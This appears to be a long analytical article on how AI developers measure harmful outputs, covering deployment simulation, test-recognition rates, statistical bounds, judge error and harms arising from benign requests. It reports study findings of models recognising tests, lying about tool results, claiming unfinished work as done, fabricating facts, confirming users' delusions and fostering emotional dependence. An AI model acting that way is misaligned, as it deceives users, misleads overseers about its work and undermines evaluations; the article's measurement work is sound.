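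The largest error was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as the simulation had predicted. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own past conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates apart from chance, so any gap too large to be chance must come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the biggest errors, and if it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test responses and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

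Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of that model's simulated deployment would have found it before release. So the method can reveal a behaviour but still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be in a later model.

Tools make simulation harder in general. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single task, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%,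 close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.6 Sol will break OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both largely cancel out. Only two changes were statistically significant at the 0.1 level: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. That threshold is lenient, since up to one in ten categories with no real change can appear to have changed.

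The final step, checking the forecasts, has not always been possible. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

### Whether a model can recognise the test

If a model can detect that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and had it classify each as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9–100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% from real traffic and 5.1% from simulated deployment. The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

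These figures show only what the model can recognise when asked, so the researchers also searched its reasoning for unprompted statements that it was being tested for alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests.

The traditional tests in this comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics. Many have obvious signs of being a test, such as exam-style questions, so the results don't show that models recognise every set of harmful requests as a test. OpenAI notes that many of its own evaluations avoid this problem by using real conversations.

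### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a judge finds no harmful outputs in a random sample of n responses. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Sheahan and Carroll note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that if a sample of 100,000 responses contains no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 0.003%. At that rate, a service that produces a billion responses a day would produce 30,000 harmful outputs a day, and the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none.

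Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than this, because a single example is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, the audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations could reliably find only kinds with a rate of at least 0.00286%. This is close to the limit for zero events in 100,000 responses, although the sample is seven times as large. The only evidence that the audit is this sensitive comes from calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

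For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the lower limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. The chemical-weapons request from the earlier example, at one in ten million, is far too rare for this method to measure. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and the developer would need a sample of about 30 million for a 95% chance.

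Sampling risky responses more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling, can make the estimated rate more precise. Suppose a million responses contain 500 harmful outputs, and a classifier that takes little compute marks 10,000 responses as risky, including 400 of the harmful ones. A uniform sample of 10,000 would contain about five harmful outputs. A sample of 5,000 risky responses and 5,000 others would contain about 200. Because this sample includes half of the risky group and 1 in 198 of the rest, each harmful output counts as 2 in the estimate if it came from the risky group and as 198 otherwise.

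The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the classifier is poor. A poor classifier does widen the margin of error, because each harmful output it misses counts as 198 if it lands in the sample. Pinterest uses a version of this method, and in three policy areas Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples of the same size. Williams and colleagues suggest the approach for future simulations. It would not help with harms that depend on a new model's added capabilities, because nobody has yet sent the messages that would reveal them.

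### When most of the judge's flags are wrong

The zero-event bound assumes that the judge never misses a harmful output. If the judge catches only one in five, the bound for 100,000 responses rises from 0.003% to 0.015%. False alarms have a larger effect, as in the earlier example of a judge with a 1% false positive rate.

Take a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a tenth of the FPR in that example. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%. In a million responses:

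| | Responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless | 999,500 | about 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 1,450 |

Only 450 of the 1,450 flags, or 31%, are correct. The measured rate is 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate. False alarms can also hide an improvement. If a new model halved the true rate, the measured rate would fall by less than a sixth.

A developer that knows the judge's error rates can correct the estimate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

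**true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)**

The corrected rate here is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.05%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains it for language models used as judges. The judge's error rates come from a calibration set, a collection of responses that both people and the judge have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes.

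When harmful outputs are rare, the correction needs a very accurate estimate of the false positive rate (FPR). If the true FPR were 0.1% but the developer estimated it at 0.12%, the corrected rate of harmful outputs would be 0.028%, little more than half the true rate. An estimate of 0.15% would make the corrected rate negative. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 human-labeled harmless responses.

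Having people check the flagged responses takes much less work. In the example, reviewers would read 1,450 flagged responses and confirm 450 as harmful. Dividing 450 by the TPR of 0.9 gives 500 harmful outputs in a million, and this calculation doesn't require the FPR.

The TPR is still hard to measure. The 50 harmful outputs the judge missed are among the 998,550 responses it did not flag, so a random check of those responses would find about one harmful output in every 20,000. A developer is more likely to estimate the TPR from responses to harmful requests, where harmful outputs are more common. But a judge that reliably recognises bomb-making instructions may be worse at recognising dangerous diet advice, so this estimate could overstate the share of harmful outputs it catches in ordinary traffic.

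Judges can miss most of the outputs they are meant to flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, estimates that when its judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share was between 29% and 56%. In one batch that contained defects, the judge flagged none, and the correction formula cannot adjust a measured rate of zero.

OpenAI's judges must raise far fewer false alarms than the judge in the example. They flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses for self-harm, so even if every flag was wrong, their FPR in that category was only about 0.004%. This rate doesn't show how many of the flags were right, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. The same judge labelled both the simulated and the real responses, so an accurate forecast shows that the simulation can predict what the judge will flag, but not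 that the flags are right.

### Who can make these measurements

Privacy usually prevents developers from sharing logs of their users' conversations with researchers or with each other. Outsiders can run a similar simulation on public conversations, such as those in WildChat, but the results are less accurate. Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's judges read to look for dishonest behaviour.

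Outsiders can check a company's methods without access to every conversation. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reports that the company gave an outside advisory group confidential details of how it samples, labels and measures violations. The group was to assess publicly whether the company's published figures, including prevalence, were accurate and meaningful.

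## Which harms come from benign requests, and how common are they?

A benign request can lead to a harmful output in at least four ways, and the user may not notice the harm. A model may add harmful detail that the user didn't ask for, agree with a false or dangerous belief, invent facts or misreport its own work, or encourage the user to depend on it emotionally. A test set of harmful requests misses all four.

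### Harmful detail nobody asked for

Researchers studied harmless prompts before chatbots became common. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took about 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and had five language models continue the first half. The models, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, had not been trained as assistants. An automated classifier scored both the openings and the continuations for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to make people leave a discussion.

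Each model continued each opening 25 times. For non-toxic openings, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic ranged from 44% to 60% across models and was 50% for GPT-3. For toxic openings, it ranged from 82% to 90%.

The 50% is the share of openings that led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries, not b. It is compatible with a rate per continuation anywhere from 2% to 50%. The rate would be 2% if each affected opening led to toxic text only once, and 50% if each did so every time. If every opening carried the same risk, the rate would be about 2.7%, because 1 − (1 − 0.027)²⁵ is about 0.5.

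Counting the worst of 25 tries also makes toxic and non-toxic openings look more alike than they are. GPT-3's figure is 87% for toxic openings, less than twice its figure for non-toxic ones. If every opening of a given kind carries the same risk, these figures imply rates per continuation of 7.8% and 2.7%, a ratio of nearly three.

The openings were also unrepresentative of harmless text. Gehman and colleagues deliberately oversampled toxic sentences, and at least a third of the non-toxic openings were the first halves of sentences the classifier had rated toxic as a whole. Some of the riskiest ended in an opening quotation mark or in words such as "full of". The study therefore showed that harmless text can lead to toxic output, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

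In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) studied the same problem in modern chatbots. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once, with content filters switched off. The annotators then rated every prompt and every response separately on the same scale, from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity), which shows when a response is worse than its prompt.

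That happened in 40 cases (3.2%), and the prompt was rated 0 in 32 of them. The models responded harmfully to 32 of the 396 safe prompts (8.1%) and 109 of the 854 harmful ones (12.8%). A filter that reviewed responses only when the prompt looked harmful would miss the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, which are 23% of all harmful responses.

One safe prompt was a single sentence stating that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument from early modern Europe. The response explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and annotators gave it a severity score of 2 for violence. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 scored 1, three scored 2 and none scored 3.

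The 8.1% is not an estimate of b for any real service, because annotators wrote the prompts around four sensitive subjects, and few resemble requests for help with homework or code. "Safe" also describes a prompt's wording rather than the user's intent. In one conversation, a user described an interest in bondage and listed equipment, and the reply was mostly advice on using it safely. Annotators rated the message 2 and the reply 3. By the definitions above, that request is benign, so at least one of the 109 harmful responses to "harmful" prompts belongs in b, if that response was harmful at all.

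A test set of harmful requests cannot capture harmful detail that the user didn't request, because every prompt is already a request for harm. If the model gives more harmful detail than the user requested, the usual binary score counts one failure, the same as if it had only complied.

### Agreement with a false or dangerous belief

Suppose someone who believes their colleagues are spying on them tells a chatbot about a faulty phone and an odd coincidence at work, then asks, "Am I imagining things?" The request breaks no rule and refusing it would not help, but harm occurs if the model confirms the belief.

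Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this and related patterns in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three kinds. A conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, put the model's moral judgements in place of the user's, or hand the user's personal decisions to the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

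Severe potential for reality distortion, which includes confirming a delusion, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. The severe forms of the other two kinds were less common, but each appeared in more than 10 per 100,000. These are rates per conversation, and a conversation may contain dozens of responses. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, but this rate describes users' situations rather than harmful output.

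In one group of severe cases, Claude treated technical glitches and chance events as proof of a conspiracy against the user, with phrases such as "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". Reality distortion most often occurred when Claude agreed with what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Most of these conversations escalated, as users treated each confirmation as grounds for a larger claim.

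The rates varied greatly by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, about 5% of those about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, which lowers the overall rate.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer who relied on complaints to find this harm would miss much of it, and one who trained a model to earn good ratings might make it worse.

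Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a model that scores responses during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Picking the responses it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, so this kind of training may not remove the problem by itself.

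OpenAI has had similar trouble with sycophancy, and by May 2025 it had rolled back a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to agree with users. When it trained GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real traffic and used the score as part of the reward. The improvement on prepared conversations described earlier may therefore partly reflect training on similar material. The random sample of real responses is better evidence that the change reached users, but OpenAI published only the relative fall, so b can't be calculated from it.

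Williams and colleagues measured an absolute rate for one dangerous form of agreement: responses that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, which they labeled "mental health". In ChatGPT traffic, the judge flagged 3.5 per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 5.2 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. These rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 76 per 100,000 for Claude, which counts conversations rather than single responses, and the definitions, judges and users also differ.

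A tester who sends only harmful requests cannot find this failure, because the danger comes from a false claim about the user's life, not from a request for forbidden material. The same agreeing response may be sensible or harmful, depending on whether the claim is true. If the harm builds up over many turns, a test that scores a single response would miss it even with the right prompt.

### Invented facts and misreported work

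Some of the most common failures in Williams and colleagues' data are forms of dishonesty. The table gives the rates per 100,000 responses that the judge found in real ChatGPT traffic. The last two rows cover help with crime, for comparison.

| Behaviour | What the judge counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
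| Misrepresented work | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 |
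| Non-violent wrongdoing | Complying with requests about other illegal conduct | 13.3 | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 fabricated facts roughly 20 times as often as it helped with violent wrongdoing. Assuming no response fell into more than one category, about 1% of its responses showed one of the four kinds of dishonesty. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, both kinds of help with crime became rarer, while the rate of lying about tools more than tripled.

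Nobody labelled these requests by intent, so the figures are, strictly speaking, unconditional rates, one for each behaviour. Under the formula, b is probably close to u for fabricated facts. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, as in the worked example, GPT-5.4 would have to fabricate facts in 32% of its responses to harmful requests for those requests to account for even half of the 322 fabrications. That is hard to believe when its overall rate is 0.3%.

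The same reasoning is much weaker for rare behaviours. Harmful requests could account for half of GPT-5.4's mental-health failures if only 0.5% of them led to such a failure. The case for attributing these failures to benign requests depends instead on the type of behaviour, since someone who describes a delusion is usually not trying to misuse the model.

OpenAI reported a broader measure of dishonesty for GPT-5. A monitor checked the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real traffic, and flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model and 4.8% of those from the older o3. On a separate test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The 81% may be lower in real traffic if deception is rarer there. The 2.1% also includes minor problems, such as leaving out citations that OpenAI's instructions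 required, sometimes when there was nothing relevant to cite.

These measures aren't designed to count honest mistakes, where the model states a falsehood and nothing in its reasoning indicates that the statement is false. OpenAI checked for those separately, using a model with web access to grade answers to prompts like those in real traffic. The share of responses with at least one major factual error was 78% lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for o3. Human reviewers agreed with the grading model's verdicts on 75% of claims.

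A test set of harmful requests cannot measure the harm that fabrication does to people who make benign requests and want true answers. If a model invents the steps of a bomb recipe, the false steps make the answer less dangerous, and a judge that looks for usable instructions should mark it as safer. If the model refuses, it states no facts to check.

Developers' selected sets of difficult conversations can have the same gap. Williams and colleagues had comparable scores from Challenging Prompts for only nine of their 20 kinds of misbehaviour. All nine concern forbidden content such as hate, violence and crime. They had no such scores for the behaviours in the first four rows of the table, or for mental health or emotional reliance.

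### Emotional dependence

Williams and colleagues classify a response as "emotional reliance" if it encourages harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the relationship between the user and the assistant. GPT-5.4 produced 32.1 such responses per 100,000, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2. This was higher than the rate for violent and non-violent wrongdoing combined (27.3).

The change between the two models is harder to interpret than its size suggests, because real rates also move while a model stays the same, as users change and OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model's release than it changed from one model to the next. But an increase of about 2.5 times in encouragement of dependence is large enough to deserve attention.

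In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, one group of dependent users consulted Claude from 40 to more than 300 times in a conversation, about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. Users who formed strong attachments most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner.

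Sharma and colleagues' measures of attachment and reliance describe users, and a user can be dependent even if no response was harmful. Claude may have urged someone to see a doctor and been ignored, and the study found that some people avoided other help despite such advice. These measures therefore cannot substitute for b, although the rate from Williams and colleagues can, because it is based on what the model wrote.

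A test made up of harmful requests will miss emotional dependence on a model, because the person at risk is the one asking and a typical message might be a greeting, a complaint about a bad day or a request for reassurance. A warm reply to any of these can be harmless, but it can do harm if it also suggests that the user needs nobody else. A judge that checks single responses for this suggestion will still miss some of the harm, since dependence can develop over months of conversations that each look innocent.

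### How often researchers publish b

Only a few studies record both the intent of a request and the harm in the response, so b is seldom reported. Williams and colleagues did not sort requests by intent, and OpenAI's deception and sycophancy figures are also unconditional.

Sharma and colleagues' method gives something very close to b, although it was not designed to. They screened out conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, reasoning that a model should not empower such a user. They then counted cases only in the remaining conversations but divided by the full sample, so the result corresponds to the second term of the formula, (1 − q)·b, measured per conversation. If 0.5% of conversations were malicious, b for severe reality distortion would be 0.0764% instead of the reported 0.076%. The true value is probably a little higher, because the screening also lost about a tenth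 of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment potential or vulnerability.

Hu and colleagues reported rates for both kinds of prompt from a second experiment. They sent six models the same 600 prompts from two public safety benchmarks and had GPT-5 judge the prompts and the responses.

| Model | Harmful responses to harmful prompts | Harmful responses to safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
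| Grok 4 | 27.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.4% | 8.6% |

For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, safe prompts led to harmful responses slightly more often than harmful prompts did. These rates are far above any measured in real traffic, and one likely reason is errors by the judge. In their first experiment, Hu and colleagues compared a GPT-5 judge with human labels and found that it was wrong about 233 of the 303 responses it labeled harmful. Its most common error was flagging educational or explanatory text that mentioned something harmful. Errors on that scale could account for the entire right-hand column.

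Public collections of chatbot conversations could help measure how often benign requests get harmful responses, since anyone can label both the requests and the responses. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two toxicity classifiers over about a million conversations. At least one of the classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages and 6.58% of the chatbot's responses. These totals don't show which responses followed which messages, so the share of unflagged messages that got a flagged response could be anywhere from zero, if every flagged response followed a flagged message, to about 7%, if none did.

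In a small sample from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the classifiers flagged more responses (4.12%) than messages (3.08%), so at least 1% of the exchanges must have paired an unflagged message with a flagged response. This looks like a lower limit on b, but an unflagged message may contain only the word "continue" and follow an earlier request for something forbidden. The classifiers detect toxic language, not intent, and they disagree widely about which messages are toxic. In WildChat, only 3.73% of messages were flagged by both.

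*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs for whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. Their agreement on the first two was only moderate. b cannot be estimated from these data for any model, because the researchers told the models that wrote the responses either to comply or to refuse, and then chose a balanced mixture. The data are meant for training and testing classifiers, which need many examples of every combination, including combinations that are rare in practice.

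*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, has since used 971 of those benign prompts for a different purpose, checking only whether a model is too cautious. Reflection did the same with its own harmless prompts for Beam.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI generated four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts, judged whether each response was safe, and grouped the results by the intent of the prompt. They were comparing "safe-completion" training, which rewards a model for safe and helpful output, with refusal training, which teaches it to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. In a controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on malicious prompts about the same.

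Dual-use requests are benign by the definitions above, so this was a reduction in b. A test with only malicious prompts would have shown almost no benefit. But the sample contains only prompts on sensitive topics, so its results apply only to the riskier part of benign traffic.

Testers who know which failure they are looking for can also write benign requests that might trigger it. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on medical conversations in which the user might be facing an emergency, and counted an error when the model didn't tell them so. Physicians helped validate the examples. Errors fell more than 50-fold from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning model. This error rate is also conditional, but the condition is a possible emergency instead of harmful intent.

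### Are these outputs really harmful?

A sceptic could accept these figures and still object that "harmful" is too strong a word for what they measure. Most of what Sharma and colleagues measured is only potential harm. They acknowledge that the same kind of potential exists between a doctor and a patient, and that people may reasonably choose to defer to someone else's advice. A person who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a former partner and is pleased with the result may not have been harmed.

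The objection applies to errors as well. A wrong date in a film review is a product fault, but few people would call it a safety failure. Hu and colleagues concede that some of the responses their judge labelled violent are faithful history, and they found that those labelled hateful tended to rebut hateful claims. If harm is defined broadly enough, b will exceed q·h in almost any service, and the finding that benign requests cause most of the harm will follow from the definition alone.

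Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief and appeared to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that seemed to go against their own values. Many of them had sent a message Claude drafted, which they later regretted sending. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, those rates correspond to about 720 and 270 cases. Both rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers could see the harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

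Tests that use harmful requests also measure potential harm. A judge that marks weapon instructions as harmful does not check whether anyone built the weapon. If potential harm is enough to count a response towards h, it should also be enough to count one towards b.

The wider definition sometimes comes from developers themselves. Williams and colleagues list encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions as disallowed content, alongside hate and help with violence. When an OpenAI model encourages emotional reliance or reinforces a delusion, its output is harmful in the sense defined at the start, because a stated policy forbids it and a named judge has flagged it.

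The objection is stronger for ordinary error. The rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 responses counts an invented drug dose the same as an invented film credit, so adding it to the rate for violent wrongdoing would give a total with little meaning. But even if only one fabrication in 20 concerned something as serious as a drug dose, there would be about 16 such fabrications per 100,000 responses, as many as the cases in which GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing.

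## Does the choice of denominator change which model looks safer?

It can. When two models receive the same requests, their order reverses only if one does better on harmful requests, the other does better on benign ones, and harmful requests are rare enough. From one ChatGPT model to the next, scores on selected conversations have often improved while rates in real traffic got worse, or the reverse. Broad rankings of models from several companies have agreed much more closely.

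### The condition for a reversal

Suppose models A and B receive the same requests. A has the lower conditional rate (h) but the higher benign-request rate (b). Subtracting B's unconditional rate from A's gives

**uA − uB = (1 − q)(bA − bB) − q(hB − hA)**

The term (1 − q)(bA − bB) is the extra harmful output that A produces on benign requests, and q(hB − hA) is what it saves on harmful ones. A has the higher unconditional rate when the extra exceeds the saving, which happens when

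**q < (bA − bB) / [(bA − bB) + (hB − hA)]**

Suppose model A produces harmful output on 2% of harmful requests and 0.05% of benign ones, while model B does so on 10% of harmful requests and 0.005% of benign ones. The models differ by 8 percentage points on harmful requests and 0.045 points on benign ones, so their overall rates are equal when harmful requests make up 0.045 / 8.045, or about 0.56%, of all requests.

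| Harmful share (q) | A's harmful outputs per 100,000 | B's harmful outputs per 100,000 | Lower u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 52.0 | 15.0 | B |
| 0.5% | 59.8 | 55.0 | B |
| 1% | 69.5 | 105.0 | A |
| 5% | 147.5 | 504.8 | A |

B would fail five times as often as A on a test with only harmful requests, but it produces harmful output slightly less often in a service where 0.5% of requests are harmful.

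Near the threshold, a small change in q can reverse the models' order by u. A developer who knew both models' h and b exactly, but knew only that q was between 0.3% and 1%, could not say which model had the lower u. Since classifiers disagree about which requests are harmful, that much uncertainty about q seems realistic.

If A is better on both kinds of request, no value of q reverses the order. The practical importance of the denominator therefore depends on how often one model is better on one kind of request and worse on the other. This could happen because training a model to refuse requests for weapons does not necessarily stop it from agreeing with a delusion. In the six-model comparison by Hu and colleagues, four of the 15 pairs fit this pattern. For example, gpt-oss-120b did better than GPT-4.1 on harmful prompts but worse on safe ones. If the reported rates are accurate, gpt-oss-120b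 has the higher u in any service where q is below 19%. But the judge in that study was wrong often enough that this pair is weak evidence that real reversals occur.

### When the models receive different requests

The condition above assumes that both models have the same q. If they don't, a model can be better on both kinds of request and still have the higher unconditional rate, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose model C has an h of 4% and a b of 0.02%, and 1% of its requests are harmful. Model D has a higher h (5%) and a higher b (0.03%), but only 0.2% of its requests are harmful. C produces 59.8 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses and D produces 39.9.

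Models can differ in q partly because people who want harmful output can choose the model more likely to give it. When q is 0.5% for both A and B, B has the lower u despite its high h. If some of those people move from A to B, so that A's q falls to 0.4% and B's rises to 0.6%, A's u becomes 57.8 per 100,000 and B's becomes 65.0. B, the more permissive model, therefore looks safer when both models answer the same sample of requests but less safe after this shift in users, which is also how the models rank by h. The shift would have the opposite effect if people with harmful intent preferred the model with the lower h, perhaps because it was free or more capable.

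There is little direct evidence about how large such shifts are. Williams and colleagues say that new applications, outside tools, world events and the time of year can change what users ask, but their data do not give q for any model.

### Selected conversations compared with real traffic

The same study has the best available test of whether rankings reverse. Williams and colleagues looked at nine categories of forbidden content across three successive updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then to GPT-5.2, and then to GPT-5.4. For each of the 27 combinations of category and update, they checked whether the failure rate on Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as the rate in production traffic.

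OpenAI selected the Challenging Prompts conversations for past failures, not for harmful intent, so the failure rate on them is not h. The comparison therefore shows whether models rank in the same order on a selected test set as in real traffic, a broader question than the trade-off between h and b.

The two measures moved in the same direction in 16 of the 27 cases and in opposite directions in eight. In the other three, all concerning extremism, neither model failed on any test conversation, so the test could not rank them. If the 24 cases without ties were independent coin tosses, 16 or more matches would occur about 8% of the time, so the test set did only a little better than guessing.

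Challenging Prompts did no better on large changes. Among the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it matched the direction of the change in seven. Three of its six misses were the extremism ties, so only three were true reversals. Deployment simulation, which has the new model answer a random sample of past conversations, matched the direction in 12.

The table shows all eight reversals.

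| Update | Category | Production, per 100,000 | Challenging Prompts failures | Simulation agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | Production |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 → 23.6 | 11.4% → 16.3% | Production |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Sexual content | 69.4 → 53.0 | 5.4% → 6.6% | Test set |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | Self-harm | 5.6 → 5.5 | 5.1% → 7.2% | Test set |
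| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | Test set |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 → 24.9 | 4.1% → 2.1% | Test set |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | Violence | 11.3 → 11.4 | 14.5% → 9.1% | Test set |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | Production |

The self-harm and violence rates barely differ between the models. With about 200,000 conversations per model, self-harm rates of 5.6 and 5.5 per 100,000 both correspond to about 11 flagged responses, and the difference in violence is just as small.

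The clearest case is violent wrongdoing, where test scores suggested that GPT-5.1 was more than twice as likely as GPT-5 to help, but the rate in real traffic fell by 44%. Flagged responses dropped from roughly 70 to 39 in samples of about 200,000, a larger change than chance would usually produce. The simulated rate also fell, from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000. Because the simulation reuses existing conversations, a change in what users were asking is unlikely to explain the drop.

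Both results can be true if GPT-5.1 became worse at the hard cases and better at the far more common easy ones. Suppose that one in every 1,000 conversations is like those in the test set. The rise in failures from 1.8% to 4.1% would then add 2.3 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses. Because the total fell by 15.5 per 100,000, failures in all other conversations would have fallen by 17.8.

This reversal probably has little to do with benign requests, because the category counts responses that comply with requests about violent harm, and most of those requests presumably come from people who mean harm. If so, a conditional rate measured on hard harmful requests would also have ranked these models differently from one measured on typical harmful requests. The test result may be partly due to chance, since an ordinary two-sample comparison of 1.8% with 4.1% needs about 400 conversations per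 model to reach significance.

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the production rate for sexual content rose by two-thirds, but the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8, in line with the test set. GPT-5.2 may have handled the same conversations better while users' requests changed. This would explain the whole gap only if requests likely to lead to this kind of failure became about 2.5 times as common.

The figures for the next update suggest that something besides the model changed. GPT-5.2 is the older model in that update, and its simulated rate is 100.3 per 100,000, close to the 88.7 in production and nearly three times the earlier forecast. Its simulated rate for violent wrongdoing also jumped, from 6.2 to 26.2. The same model's rates should not differ that much between simulations unless the sampled conversations or the sampling itself differed. So the reversals from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 are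 poor evidence that a selected test set misranks models on the same traffic.

In the three remaining cases, all about help with crime, simulation and production both contradicted the test set. In the last case, the test score barely changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the two models as generally on par and reports significant improvements only for non-violent crime and self-harm.

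### How stable are the test scores?

The 16 matches are also weaker evidence than they look. On Challenging Prompts, every category with any failures got worse from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and all of them improved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In production, five rates rose and four fell in the first update, then three rose and six fell in the second. Because the test's categories all moved together, some would have matched production even if the test could not tell the categories apart.

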